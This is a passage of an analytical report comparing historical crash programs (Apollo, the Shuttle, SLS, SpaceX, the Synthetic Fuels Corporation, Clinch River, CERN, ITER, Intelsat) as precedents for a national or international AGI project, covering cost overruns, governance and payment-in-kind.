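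The Shuttle best supports the view that NASA's later designs had too many users. To reach 48 flights a year, it had to carry nearly every American satellite, including the military's. The Air Force wanted a very large cargo bay and wings that would let the Shuttle glide far to one side during descent, and both made it heavier and harder to protect from heat. Physics Today's *Cheap access to space still a distant dream* (2011) also attributes the Shuttle's cost to its size and design compromises, and says that 35,000 people serviced and maintained the fleet. By contrast, the Webb telescope had one main group of users, astronomers, and it worked. Apollo's engineers could judge most design choices by whether they helped land people on the Moon, while NASA's current plan for the Moon and Mars has 63 objectives, most of which rely on SLS.

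None of these explanations accounts for all four programs, and they overlap. For example, NASA looked for more Shuttle users because money was scarce, and those users' demands then made the Shuttle more expensive.

Some of the decline may be regression to the mean. People compare later programs with Apollo because it was NASA's most spectacular success. If a program's outcome depends partly on luck, the programs that follow an exceptional one will usually look worse even if the agency is just as good. Apollo had some luck, since it still met its deadline after the fire of 1967.

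### NASA and SpaceX

Ansar and Flyvbjerg (2022) offer a different explanation in *How to Solve Big Problems*. They argue that NASA builds one-off projects in large leaps, while SpaceX, the rocket company Elon Musk founded in 2002, builds a "platform", a basic design that it repeats and improves in small steps. They compared 181 NASA missions from 1963 to 2019 with 22 SpaceX missions, though only some of these missions had usable data on overruns.

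| Measure | NASA | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Missions with data on cost overrun | 118 | 16 |
| Mean cost overrun | 90% | 1% |
| Median cost overrun | 46% | 1.5% |
| Mean time from go-ahead to launch | 82 months | 49 months |
| Mean schedule overrun | 57% | 40% |

SpaceX's rockets are also far cheaper to use. Ansar and Flyvbjerg put the cost of lifting a kilogram into low orbit on its Falcon Heavy at $1,400, one forty-fourth of the Shuttle's cost. NASA verified that SpaceX had spent about $390 million developing the Falcon 9 and the smaller rocket before it, and estimated that developing the Falcon 9 would have cost NASA between $1.7 billion and $4 billion.

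The cost overruns are much less comparable. NASA's baseline is the estimate at the decision to build, while SpaceX's is its bid for a contract. Flyvbjerg's side had insisted on this distinction in its dispute with Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, and Ansar and Flyvbjerg admit that the difference probably favors SpaceX. They answer that the company could not have underpriced its launches tenfold and stayed solvent. This is a good defense of the claim that SpaceX is cheaper, but not of the overrun figure, because a customer who buys a launch at a fixed price pays close to the bid even when the company's own costs double. A fixed price can't hide delays, however. Every SpaceX mission with data ran late, and the difference from NASA in average schedule overrun could easily be chance.

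NASA and SpaceX also do different work and take different risks. Ansar and Flyvbjerg treat them as sharing the goal of getting things into space, but their examples of NASA's approach include Mars Observer, a probe lost in 1993 with eight scientific instruments on board. Launching a satellite is a more repeatable task than building a new probe for another planet. SpaceX could also learn from uncrewed rockets that exploded, while NASA had to put a crew on the Shuttle's first flight because the ship could not land itself.

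SpaceX started with decades of NASA's knowledge, and the heat shield on its Dragon capsule uses a version of a material NASA invented. The company also depended on NASA's money. Ansar and Flyvbjerg acknowledge that SpaceX "owes its very existence" to NASA, and they count its success as NASA's too, because the agency chose in the mid-2000s to buy some launches at fixed prices.

Comparing NASA with SpaceX alone also introduces survivorship bias, because it leaves out the companies that failed. In 2006 NASA chose SpaceX and Rocketplane Kistler to develop cargo ships, and it dropped Kistler the next year for failing to raise enough private money. Kistler's replacement, Orbital Sciences, did develop a working ship.

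The label "platform" may also depend on hindsight. The Shuttle was a reusable vehicle that NASA meant to fly every week for many kinds of customer, which sounds much like a platform. Ansar and Flyvbjerg class it as a one-off because NASA could not update it. That criticism of the design is fair, but planners in 1972 probably would not have described their project that way. SpaceX's approach has also not yet solved the Moon landing. The paper describes Starship as "close to returning humans to the Moon" after a test in 2021, but the Artemis III crew will dock with Starship without going inside.

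Even so, the cost comparison is strong evidence against building new rockets the way NASA built SLS, but weaker evidence about one-off projects in general. Ansar and Flyvbjerg class both the Manhattan Project and Apollo as one-off projects, so they would presumably regard the two programs as exceptions to a poor record.

### Whether NASA can repeat Apollo

Isaacman thinks it can. In his October remarks he said that NASA needs no new management philosophy, only the "playbook" that took it from the first crewed Apollo flight to the first landing in nine months. That speed relied on years of earlier spending. As he noted, when the first crew came home in October 1968, the rocket for the next mission was already on the launch pad and the one after that was in the assembly building. He aims to launch SLS at least once a year.

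NASA's later record is strong evidence against the idea that Apollo's method resides in the agency itself. NASA kept its centers, many of its contractors and its experience, and it deliberately copied Apollo's plan in Constellation, but that program was canceled and the rocket that followed flew six years late. An advocate can reply that the method includes the conditions of the 1960s, when the government was willing to pay quickly for one goal and leave the design to engineers. The evidence is consistent with this, although several conditions changed together in the four programs, so they can't show which ones mattered. It would also mean that NASA can't repeat the method on its own, because only presidents and Congress can supply those conditions, and they have done so for a Moon landing only once.

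NASA could still land astronauts on the Moon in 2028, but that would be 22 years after the start of Constellation, the program that produced Orion. Apollo 11 landed eight years after Kennedy's speech.

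## The energy crash programs of the 1970s and 1980s

In the 1970s two presidents cited the Moon landing when they promised to free the United States from foreign oil, and one of them also cited the atomic bomb.

### Independence by 1980

In October 1973 Arab oil producers stopped shipping oil to the United States because it had supported Israel in that month's war. On November 7 President Nixon told the country that its oil supply that winter would fall 10 to 17 percent short of demand. In the speech, *Address given by Richard Nixon* (1973), he described the Manhattan Project and Apollo and concluded that Americans "can do extraordinary things" when they face a clear goal. He then announced Project Independence, which was meant to enable the country to meet its own energy needs by 1980.

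In 1980 the United States still imported more than a third of its oil, about the same share as in 1973. It did not produce as much energy as it used until 2019.

Nixon had also promised to spend far more than the Manhattan Project had cost, and the government did. The Congressional Research Service compared the programs in 2008 prices:

| Program | Total cost | Average per year | Share of GDP in peak year |
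|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | $22 billion | $4 billion | 0.4% |
| Apollo, 1960–73 | $98 billion | $7 billion | 0.4% |
| Federal energy research, 1975–80 | $40 billion | $7 billion | 0.1% |
| Federal energy research, 1974–2008 | $118 billion | $3 billion | 0.1% |

In its best-funded years, energy research cost as much per year as Apollo had on average. Because the economy had grown, this was a smaller share of it, and the money was spread across many technologies, but a shortage of money can't be the main reason the country missed Nixon's target.

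### The Synthetic Fuels Corporation

The second oil shock came in 1979, after the Iranian revolution interrupted Iran's exports. Drivers waited in long lines for gasoline, and politicians in Washington turned to synthetic fuels, which are oil and gas made from materials such as coal and oil shale.

According to Breetz's *Fueled by Crisis* (2013), two congressional staff members who had visited coal-to-oil plants in South Africa proposed a target of 500,000 barrels a day, roughly what the American armed forces used. The House leadership raised the target to 2 million barrels a day by 1990, and the House passed the bill by 368 votes to 25. The Congressional Research Service estimated that even large subsidies could not produce more than 100,000 to 200,000 barrels a day. The House bill offered $3 billion and the Senate was considering $5 billion when President Carter asked for $88 billion in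 July. In the same speech, his *Address on the Energy Crisis* (1979), he reminded Americans that they had put a man on the Moon ten years earlier.

Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in 1980, with production targets of 500,000 barrels a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992. It allotted $88 billion, of which slightly less than $20 billion was available immediately. *The Death of Synfuels*, an article in *Resources* by the energy economist Hans Landsberg, points out that a plant making 50,000 barrels a day would have cost $3.5 billion to $4.5 billion, and that nobody had built one. Meeting the first target would have required ten such plants in seven years, at a total cost of $35 billion to $45 billion.

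The Synthetic Fuels Corporation expected private companies to pay part of the cost. It offered them loan guarantees and price guarantees, under which the government pays the difference if the market price falls below an agreed level. But oil prices began to fall in 1982, and most companies dropped their projects. By July 1984 the corporation had signed contracts for two projects with a combined output of 9,500 barrels a day, less than 2 percent of the 1987 target, according to *Synthetic Fuels Corporation's progress in aiding synthetic fuels development*, a report by Congress's auditors. Congress removed the target later that year, and in December 1985 President Reagan signed a law closing the corporation the following April.

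Estimates of the government's losses range from about $2 billion (Hart 2017, *Across the "Second Valley of Death"*) to $3 billion (*New Technology Policy?*, in *Regulation*). Both figures are a small fraction of the $88 billion in Carter's plan.

The Great Plains plant in North Dakota, which turned coal into gas, worked technically but failed financially. The Department of Energy had guaranteed its loan before the Synthetic Fuels Corporation took over the main program. Its sponsors put in about $537 million and borrowed $1.54 billion. GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported in *Synthetic Fuels* (1985) that the plant was finished on schedule and met its production criteria after some early technical trouble. By then gas was too cheap for the plant to make money, so the department refused to approve more aid, and the sponsors defaulted on the loan. The department took over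 the plant and later sold it to an electricity cooperative, which ran it for decades.

### The Clinch River reactor

The Clinch River Breeder Reactor in Tennessee was meant to demonstrate the same type of fuel-breeding reactor as Japan's Monju. In the 1960s its planners assumed that electricity use would keep growing quickly, uranium would run short and the nuclear industry would keep booming, so the country would need breeder reactors by 1990. In an interview with Michaud, *LINDA R. COHEN, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*, the economist, who studied the project, said all three assumptions had clearly failed by 1975. The government kept trying to build the reactor for another eight years.

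In the early 1970s officials expected the plant to cost well under $1 billion. By 1983 the Congressional Budget Office thought the cost might exceed $4 billion, according to a press account quoted in Managerial Econ's *How good is the government at "picking" new technologies?* (2011). Congress ended the project that year, after the government had spent $1.7 billion on designs, components and clearing some of the ground. Hart's figure of more than $5 billion is probably in later prices.

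Carter had opposed the reactor but lacked the votes to stop it. Reagan supported it, as did Howard Baker, the Senate majority leader, who came from Tennessee. According to Downsizing Government's *Energy Subsidies*, the Senate narrowly voted to cut off its funding.

A database of finished projects like Flyvbjerg's would leave out the reactor, along with nearly all the synthetic-fuel plants that companies proposed and dropped.

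### Solar cells

The federal government began supporting solar cells in the same years, but in a different way. It paid for research and bought batches of panels from several manufacturers, raising the required quality each time. Its target was a panel price of 50 cents a watt by 1986, in 1975 prices, and it missed that target by a wide margin. In 1991 Cohen called the program a technical success but noted that it had not produced a huge industry.

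Since then the price of solar panels has fallen to less than 1 percent of its mid-1970s level, and after about four decades solar power became one of the cheapest ways to generate electricity. Other countries deserve much of the credit, since Japan and Germany subsidized buyers and Chinese factories later made most of the panels. It is hard to say how much later the price would have fallen without the American program.

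Hart's distinction between complex systems and commodity goods helps explain why solar cells could keep improving after their first program ended. A new type of nuclear plant has millions of parts that may interact in unexpected ways, so someone has to build one at full size to find out whether it works. Solar panels come off a production line, so a manufacturer can apply what it learns from one batch to the next. Solar farms also had the smallest average overrun in Flyvbjerg's data.

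### Why weak programs survive

*The Technology Pork Barrel* (1991), by Cohen and her fellow economist Roger Noll with contributions from Jeffrey Banks, covers federal programs to develop synthetic fuels, the breeder reactor and solar cells, as well as the Space Shuttle, a supersonic airliner and communications satellites.

In *The Technology Pork Barrel*, Linda Cohen and Roger Noll compared the costs and benefits of six federal technology programs and found only the satellite program clearly worthwhile. Cohen told Michaud that she did not call a program a failure just because it was never commercially successful. The government spends some money to learn whether a technology will work, and it should change the program if the technology probably won't. It did not do so in four of the six cases.

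One clear success in six is not a base rate for crash programs. The six were large American programs to develop technology with a commercial use, and there is no reason to think they were a random sample even of those. The book is more valuable for its explanation, which Cohen and Noll had set out in *The Political Economy of Government Programs to Promote New Technology* (1983). They argued that such projects are not especially attractive to politicians at first. Once a project has begun, though, politicians have reasons to:

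- hurry through the research and start building;
- continue after it becomes clear that the project won't be worth its cost;
- redefine the goals so that commercial use matters less.

Construction brings contracts and jobs to particular districts, while the whole country shares the cost. Clinch River had subcontractors all over the United States, and its growing budget displaced research that might have been more useful. Cohen also thought scientists learned to prefer big projects because small ones were easier to cancel.

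This account fits the reactor better than it does synthetic fuels. Breetz found that no major lobby had asked for a program as large as the Synthetic Fuels Corporation. The oil industry and environmental groups opposed it, and the coal industry supported it only reluctantly. She argues that the president and Congress competed to propose larger programs because each wanted to be seen leading in a crisis. Both explanations can be true, since a crisis can start a program and local contracts can then keep it going. The corporation had signed few contracts when oil prices fell, which may be one reason it closed within six years while Clinch River lasted 14.

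Later experience suggests that governments can stop weak projects. Hart followed 53 energy demonstration projects that the Department of Energy started between 2009 and 2011. By June 2017, 28 were complete, 11 were officially active and 14 had ended early, including many of the largest. Most of their money came from the 2009 stimulus law, which set a deadline for finishing them and spared them annual votes in Congress. The exception was FutureGen, a plant for capturing carbon dioxide from coal, which the Bush administration ended in 2008 but politicians from Illinois, where it was to stand, helped to revive. The department ended it again in 2015, after its budget had grown from $950 million to $1.65 billion, though it had spent only about $120 million to $130 million.

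### One buyer or a market

The Congressional Research Service concluded that the Manhattan Project and Apollo were limited models for energy research. Each had one specific goal, while energy research had several that could conflict, such as cheap fuel and a cleaner environment. The government was also the customer for the bomb and the Moon landing, whereas private companies and households would decide whether to buy a new kind of energy. Researchers quoted in Live Science's *Can Energy Innovation Learn From the Manhattan and Apollo Projects?* also said that the success of the two programs "did not depend on the widespread adoption by individuals and firms".

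Landsberg's figures show how much a synthetic-fuel plant's finances depended on the price of oil. A $4 billion plant running at its full 50,000 barrels a day would make about 18 million barrels a year. If its owners needed 10 percent of the construction cost each year to repay lenders and investors, that would come to $400 million, or about $22 a barrel, before they bought any coal or paid any workers. Oil sold for about $35 a barrel in 1981, which left $13 for everything else. For much of 1986 it sold for less than $15, so the plant would have lost money even if it had run as designed and coal and labor had been free.

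No change in market prices could have undermined the atomic bomb project in this way, because the Army wanted a weapon that nobody else was selling. It kept paying even as the cost rose far above the early estimates. The Space Shuttle fell between the bomb and the energy programs. The government paid to build it, but the savings depended on attracting enough satellites to launch.

A program whose only buyer is the government doesn't have to compete in a market, but it can still fail in other ways. Libya's bomb program had a willing buyer and failed, and the American government lost interest in Moon landings after 1972. The difference between government and market buyers explains why a program like Great Plains could reach its technical goal and still default, but it doesn't show that government-only programs usually succeed.

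### Programs as insurance

Defenders of the synthetic-fuel program object to judging it by the later fall in oil prices. Landsberg called it "national energy insurance", and in 1980 few forecasters expected oil to become cheap again. The United States was importing about 6 million barrels a day, which cost about $210 million at $35 a barrel. By that measure the premium was low, since a loss of $2 billion to $3 billion equaled only 10 to 14 days of imports.

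But the program would have covered little of the loss even if prices had stayed high. The 9,500 barrels a day under contract in 1984 came to less than 0.2 percent of imports. Even the 12 or so projects the corporation hoped to support by early 1985 would have supplied only about 2 percent. More companies would presumably have stayed if oil had remained expensive, but their plants would have taken years to build.

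The insurance was also cheap largely because the program missed its targets. Under guarantees set $20 above the market price, the government would have owed about $3.7 billion a year if plants had made 500,000 barrels a day, and about $14.6 billion if they had made 2 million. Cohen and Noll similarly thought the corporation avoided being a bigger fiasco only because it spent slowly.

The better defense of the program is that it produced knowledge. According to Hart, the energy scholars Laura Diaz Anadon and Gregory Nemet concluded in 2014 that it had shown the viability of technologies that companies later used commercially. John Deutch of MIT considers the corporation a model for future programs because it could hire and choose projects more freely than the Department of Energy. Landsberg also thought the country had learned something, but he believed learning should have been the goal from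 the beginning. Engineers would have learned most of what they needed from a few plants of different types, and the production target of half a million barrels a day made the program more expensive and rushed.

The insurance argument is much weaker for Clinch River. The reactor was a hedge against a uranium shortage. That danger had receded by 1975, but the project continued for eight more years.

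### Which kind of buyer an AI project would have

Whether a national AGI project would have to compete for customers depends on what its sponsors wanted from it. If a government wanted AGI mainly for its armed forces and intelligence agencies, the government would be the only customer that mattered and might accept almost any price. If it wanted faster economic growth or a larger share of the world market, the project would need companies and households to choose its system over others.

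Even a government that wanted AGI only for itself would be in a different position from the Army in 1942, because private companies already build and sell advanced AI. If one of them offered something nearly as good, officials would have to explain why they were not buying it. Costs would also be falling. Berg and Ho assume that computing power per dollar rises 30 percent a year, which halves the cost of a given training run in a little over two and a half years. A state that paid heavily to be first could therefore find, as the owners of Great Plains did, that its product worked but others could supply the same thing for less. The spending might still be worthwhile if the government valued the early lead itself for military reasons.

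MacAskill's proposal would avoid much of this competition by banning the most advanced training runs outside the project. The ban would bring the project closer to the Manhattan Project's position, but only if members could enforce it and nonmembers could not catch up. The government would also lose the private competition that might have revealed a cheaper method.

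## International science and technology projects, from CERN to ITER

MacAskill's project would also be owned by several governments, unlike most of the programs discussed so far. Supporters of a shared AI project usually cite CERN as the precedent. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) also cites the International Space Station and ITER, an unfinished fusion reactor in France, because all three involved cooperation between geopolitical rivals. In *We Need a Human Genome Project for Artificial Intelligence*, Coral prefers the program that first read most of the human genetic code.

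The table adds three projects that such proposals cite less often. The costs of the two colliders and the space station come mainly from Giudice, and ITER's from the Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025).

| Project | Start | Members | Planned and actual cost | Planned and actual date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large Hadron Collider (CERN) | Approved 1994 | 19 European states, with outside help | CHF 2.6 billion; CHF 3.8 billion (materials) | 2005; first beam 2008 | Found the Higgs boson in 2012 |
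| ITER | 2007 | EU, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, US | $10 billion; about $20 billion forecast | First experiments 2020; now 2034 | Unfinished |
| International Space Station | Proposed 1984, treaty 1998 | 15 states | $17.4 billion; $96 billion including operation (1998 estimate) | 1994; first crew 2000, complete 2011 | Crewed since 2000 |
| Human Genome Project | 1990 | US, UK, Japan, France, Germany, China | $3 billion; $2.7 billion in 1991 prices | 2005; 2003 | Read about 92% of the genome |
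| ELDO (European rocket) | 1964 | Six European states and Australia | £70 million; estimate had more than doubled by 1966 | Mid-1960s; never | No satellite in orbit; ended 1973 |
| Intelsat | 1964 | US, Canada, Japan, Australia and European states at first | No comparable figure; members earned returns | Global coverage 1967; 1969 | Ran the global system; privatized 2001 |
| Superconducting Super Collider | Approved 1987 | US, seeking partners | $4.4 billion; $11.8 billion forecast in 1993 | Late 1990s; never | Canceled 1993 |

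Four of the seven projects reached their main goal, two failed, and ITER's outcome is not yet known. Only the Human Genome Project met its original deadline and budget.

### CERN and its cost crisis

Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954. Members pay in cash, roughly in proportion to national income, but each has one vote on the CERN Council. Most decisions need a simple majority, but the budget needs two thirds. The laboratory's staff design the accelerators at a single site near Geneva and buy the parts from companies.

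CERN built the Large Hadron Collider in a 27-kilometer tunnel it had dug for an earlier accelerator. In 2001 its managers told the CERN Council that they needed about CHF 850 million more to finish the project. The accelerator itself accounted for about CHF 480 million of this, an 18 percent overrun. Member states did not raise their contributions. The Council ordered an outside review under Robert Aymar, then the director of ITER. CERN cut other research, borrowed €300 million from the European Investment Bank and delayed the start by two years. Days after the first beam, an electrical fault damaged dozens of magnets, so high-energy research began only in 2010.

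CERN could absorb the overrun because it had a steady income and other work to cut, which a new organization with a single project would have lacked. The overrun was also fairly small. Even the CHF 3.8 billion in the table, which includes research, injectors and tests that the first budget may have left out, is only 44 percent above the plan.

### How ITER's members pay in parts

ITER is designed to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, for 400 seconds at a time. It will not generate electricity. Europe, as host, pays 45.6 percent of the construction cost and the other six members pay 9.1 percent each, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The members contribute mostly in kind, by delivering components, systems or buildings.

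ITER's members agreed on a value for each component, and each took on enough components to cover its share. Each member's own agency orders the parts, usually from companies at home, and ships them to France, where the central ITER Organization assembles them. A member gets credit for the agreed value, whatever the part costs to make.

Governments like this arrangement because their own industries get the contracts and learn the technology. The American law authorizing participation required the country's share of high-technology components to be at least proportionate to its payments, and ruled out paying for cost overruns on other members' components.

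ITER's members bargained over the work as well as the money. According to a European Commission document, Europe compensated Japan for losing the contest to host the reactor. It transferred to Japan the work on components worth about 10 percent of the construction cost, accepted more Japanese staff than Japan's contribution warranted, and agreed to support a Japanese candidate for director-general.

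Payment in kind makes sensible design changes harder. If a change to one magnet added $10 million to Japan's costs and saved Europe $50 million, an organization that paid for everything from one budget would make the change and save $40 million. Under ITER's system, Japan would bear the extra cost while Europe got the saving, so someone would have to negotiate compensation first.

The members also divided some systems very finely. Antena 3's *Cum a ajuns Rusia să colaboreze la cel mai mare reactor termonuclear*, a Romanian report based on an article in The Economist, says six members make magnets, three share the exhaust system and two share the cooling. Michel Claessens, a former head of communication at ITER, blames members' insistence on making critical parts themselves.

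South Korea made four of the nine sectors of ITER's vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will hold the hot gas, and Europe made the other five. Workers have to weld the sectors together with great precision. In July 2023 they had to remove a sector that had been installed 15 months earlier (Thomas, 2023, *Fusion Ambitions Running Up Against Budget Caps, ITER Troubles*). Correcting the edges where the sectors meet took three years.

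Nobody knows ITER's total cost, because members pay directly for the components that make up more than 80 percent of it (Physics Today's *ITER costs are pinned down with caveats*). The Congressional Research Service reports that the estimate has roughly doubled from $10 billion, adjusted for inflation. BNN Bloomberg (2024) gives an original figure of about $5 billion and a later one above $22 billion. In 2018 the US Department of Energy put the total at $65 billion, while the ITER Organization stood by $22 billion (Physics Today's *ITER disputes DOE’s cost estimate of fusion project* (2018)). ITER's overrun could therefore be around 100 percent or several times that, depending on which estimates are used.

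### Who can block a decision

The ITER treaty requires unanimity among its seven members for only 12 kinds of decision, including the total budget, according to the text in Law Insider's *Common use of Council Clause in Contracts*. Critics often say the project is slow because all seven must agree on everything, but on other matters members try to reach consensus and, if that fails, vote with weights that reflect their contributions. If the weights matched the cost shares and a simple majority were enough, Europe would need only one other member to win a vote.

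A member can probably obstruct ITER more effectively by withholding components than by voting in the Council. The other members can outvote Russia, but they can't make a Russian factory deliver a magnet. Pietro Barabaschi, ITER's director-general, told The Economist that the project could replace any member's contribution, but that finding substitutes could cause delays. Russia has kept supplying parts since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, though with more paperwork.

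### The revised plan of 2024

ITER's 2016 plan scheduled "First Plasma" for 2025. The ITER Organization's *Summary of Presentation by Pietro Barabaschi, ITER Director-General* (2024) says it had been publicly clear since October 2020 that this date could not be met. The organization proposed a new plan only in June 2024, so for more than three years managers kept an official schedule they knew they could not meet.

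| Milestone | 2016 plan | 2024 plan |
|---|---|---|
| First operation | 2025, a brief low-energy test | 2034, start of research |
| Full magnetic energy | 2033 | 2036 |
| Fusion with deuterium alone | About 2035 | 2035 |
| Fusion with deuterium and tritium, the main goal | 2035 | 2039 |

Headlines about a ten-year delay compared the dates in the first row, which are for very different events. The 2025 test would have used less than 1 percent of the machine's full current, and workers would then have spent years adding parts. Under the new plan, they will install many of those parts before the first run. The main goal was delayed by four years. The plan added about €5 billion to the cost, according to Science|Business' *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun*, which also mentions a halt imposed by the French nuclear regulator. Changing the material of the reactor's inner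 wall from beryllium to tungsten accounts for about $1 billion of the increase, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Barabaschi attributed the delay partly to the pandemic, quality problems and the difficulty of building parts nobody had made before. He also conceded that some planning had been too optimistic.

The project has done better since. The ITER Council endorsed the overall approach in November 2024 but asked for lower risks and costs (ITER Organization's *35th ITER Council Meeting* (2024)). A year later, ITER Organization's *37th ITER Council Meeting* (2025) reported that work was somewhat ahead of schedule and under the planned cost. In June 2026 the Council was still measuring progress against the 2024 plan and announced no new dates (ITER Organization's *38th ITER Council Meeting* (2026)). By October 2026 the last vacuum vessel sector had reached the site, and workers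 had installed the sixth of nine large modules almost half a year early, according to 24 Канал's *Ключевую деталь термоядерного реактора ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла*. However, a two-year-old plan is easier to keep to than one from 2007, and the most uncertain work, running the reactor, hasn't begun.

Private companies may reach some milestones before ITER. Antena 3 reports that Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American startup, expects its first plasma by 2027. ITER would still do useful science, but it could lose its place as the leading fusion experiment before it starts operating.

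### Other ways of dividing the work

Dividing the genome among laboratories in six countries didn't stop the Human Genome Project. The United States and Britain did most of the sequencing. The laboratories produced data in a common format, so one could redo another's faulty sequence without sending anything back to a factory. In 1998 a private company, Celera, announced that it would sequence the genome faster, and the public project sped up.

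The space station's parts did have to fit together, but NASA led the project and paid for most of it. NASA still depended on its partners. Russia was short of money in the 1990s, and its main living module reached orbit in 2000, about two years late. Giudice notes that in 1993 the House of Representatives saved the station by one vote, within days of voting to end the Superconducting Super Collider. He considers the station's scientific case rather weak but thinks the agreements with other countries worked in its favor, which suggests that international commitments can protect poor projects as well as good ones.

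ELDO, the European Launcher Development Organisation, had no such leader. Britain adapted a canceled missile as the first stage of ELDO's Europa rocket, France built the second stage, and West Germany built the third. Each government managed its own contractors, and ELDO's small central staff had little power over them. The British stage was reliable, but every attempt to reach orbit failed.

Europe's next rocket, Ariane, makes an unusually good comparison because many of the same countries and companies had worked on Europa. France paid about 60 percent of the cost, and its space agency ran the whole development. Ariane reached orbit on its first flight, in December 1979. Its success suggests that management made a large difference, although the engineers had also learned from Europa's failures.

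### The collider that looked for partners too late

The Superconducting Super Collider would have reached almost three times the energy of CERN's Large Hadron Collider, in a new tunnel in Texas about 87 kilometers around. The Department of Energy counted on foreign governments for about $1.7 billion. India pledged $50 million, and Japan never committed. The United States had already chosen the design and the site and had presented the machine as a way to keep American leadership in physics, so other governments had little reason to pay for it. European governments were also planning their own collider at CERN.

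Congress canceled the Superconducting Super Collider in October 1993, after almost $2 billion had been spent. Giudice points to the end of the Cold War and pressure to cut the federal deficit. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky blamed bureaucracy, arguing that close supervision by the Department of Energy discouraged necessary design changes and placed scientists too low in the chain of decisions. Neither account makes the lack of international partners the main cause, but a treaty would have made it harder for Congress to withdraw after the cost estimate more than doubled.

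### Why Intelsat worked

MacAskill's plan borrows from the precedent of Intelsat. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how Intelsat began. In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company, to set up a global satellite system with other countries. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European states signed an interim agreement to own the system jointly, with COMSAT as its manager.

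Members invested money, paid for the calls and broadcasts they sent by satellite, and shared the returns. COMSAT put the satellites out to competitive tender. A country's companies could expect contracts in proportion to its investment only if their price and quality were competitive, which is nearly the opposite of ITER's rule.

Each member's share of the votes depended on its expected use, measured by telephone traffic. This gave the United States just over 60 percent, and the agreement guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 percent from other members, so some European support was necessary. If members remained deadlocked for 60 days over the budget, contracts or launches, another 8.5 percent was enough. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly that, so if all three sided with the United States, the Europeans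 could delay such a decision but not block it. The members took most decisions unanimously.

The first satellite flew in April 1965, and the system covered every inhabited continent by 1969. This was still fast, though about two years later than the goal in the interim agreement.

Forethought attributes the speed of the negotiations to American eagerness, the small number of parties and the decision to leave the hardest disputes for later. The balance of power probably mattered as much. The United States had the satellites, rockets and money to build the system alone, and COMSAT had ordered the first satellite before anyone signed. European governments considered a rival system but lacked the technology. The United States later lost some of its control, when a permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped its vote at 40 percent and took management away from COMSAT.

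Forethought is candid about the limits of the comparison:

- AGI would matter much more to armed forces than communications satellites did, so the United States might be less willing to share it.
- Governments had developed much of the satellite technology, and the US government controlled the launchers, while private companies lead in AI.
- The United States needs its allies more for AI, because the Netherlands and Taiwan supply essential parts of the chip industry. This gives the allies more to bargain with but could slow the talks.
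- Forethought studied only Intelsat's early years and takes no position on whether an international AGI project is a good idea.

Postponing disputes would be especially risky for AGI. European governments accepted a weak position in 1964 partly because everyone expected the American lead to shrink. If an early lead in AGI grew instead, a promise to renegotiate might be worth very little to the junior members. Forethought notes that the United States might not offer such a promise if its dominance were increasing.

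Intelsat also wasn't necessarily faster than a private system would have been. The telephone company AT&T wanted to build its own satellite network, and Forethought thinks this would probably have been the quickest way to an international system, though not a global one. The US government preferred a slower route because it wanted coverage of developing countries and didn't want AT&T to have a monopoly.

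Forethought reasonably calls Intelsat a "proof of concept", but like the Manhattan Project and Apollo, it can't show how often such projects work.

### Whether the sample is large enough

Unlike the failures, the successful projects seem to have had one body that controlled the design and contracts, and one member with enough money and technology to lead.

| Project | One body controlled design and contracts | One leading member | Reached its goal |
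|---|---|---|---|
| Large Hadron Collider | Yes | No | Yes |
| Intelsat | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human Genome Project | No | Yes | Yes |
| Space station | No | Yes | Yes |
| ELDO | No | No | No |
| ITER | No | No | Undecided |
| Super Collider | Yes | Yes | No |

Every successful project had at least one of the two features, and ELDO, which failed, had neither. The Super Collider had both and failed, but it never became an international collaboration. If it is excluded for that reason, the pattern has no exceptions but rests on a single failure. Some of the classifications are also debatable. For instance, NASA had a lot of say over how the space station's parts fitted together.

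Even a perfect match would mean little with so few cases. Six of the projects have a known outcome, four successes and two failures. If each project had a 50 percent chance of having a feature unrelated to success, that feature would separate the successes from the failures perfectly about 3 percent of the time (2 × 0.5⁶). Someone who tried ten such features would have about a 27 percent chance of finding at least one that fits perfectly, and it is easy to think of ten features when examining seven famous projects.

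The better evidence comes from within individual projects, such as the change from Europa to Ariane or the misfitting sectors at ITER. It supports giving one body control over anything whose parts must fit together. An international AI project could do this fairly easily, since members could contribute cash or standard chips.

Four successes in six is a poor guide to how likely governments are to agree on a project at all, because the list contains only projects that got far enough to spend money. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would own the world's dangerous atomic facilities, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Physicists finished the design of an International Linear Collider in 2013, and no government has agreed to host it. People remember these two proposals because the first concerned the bomb and the second had extensive design work behind it. Most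 ideas for joint projects were probably dropped in committee or in diplomatic correspondence, and nobody has counted them.

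## Earlier state programs in computing and artificial intelligence

In the 1980s Japan, the United States and Britain each ran a national program to develop more intelligent computers. People who want a Manhattan Project for AI seldom mention them. The European Union later tried to simulate the human brain, and the United States ran a program to build much faster supercomputers.

| Program | Years | Money | Goal | Main results |
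|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | 1982–92 | About $400 million | Computers that reason from stored knowledge | Parallel computers and logic software that industry hardly used |
| Strategic Computing (US) | 1983–93 | $1 billion | Machines that see, hear, speak and think | Parallel computers, speech recognition, planning software |
| Alvey (Britain) | 1983–88 | £350 million | A more competitive computer industry | Joint research and trained staff |
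| Human Brain Project (EU) | 2013–23 | About €600 million | A simulation of the human brain | Brain atlas, research software |
| Exascale Computing Project (US) | 2016–24 | $1.8 billion, plus the machines | Useful computing at 10^18 calculations a second | Software for three such machines, all now built |

### Japan's Fifth Generation

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) set up a research institute in Tokyo, ICOT, and staffed it with engineers on loan from computer companies. ICOT wanted machines that would draw conclusions from facts and rules, instead of being told what to do step by step as in an ordinary program. Given a rule defining grandmothers and the facts that Anna is Ben's mother and Ben is Clara's father, such a machine would infer that Anna is Clara's grandmother. ICOT aimed for 100 million such inferences a second, using many processors at once.

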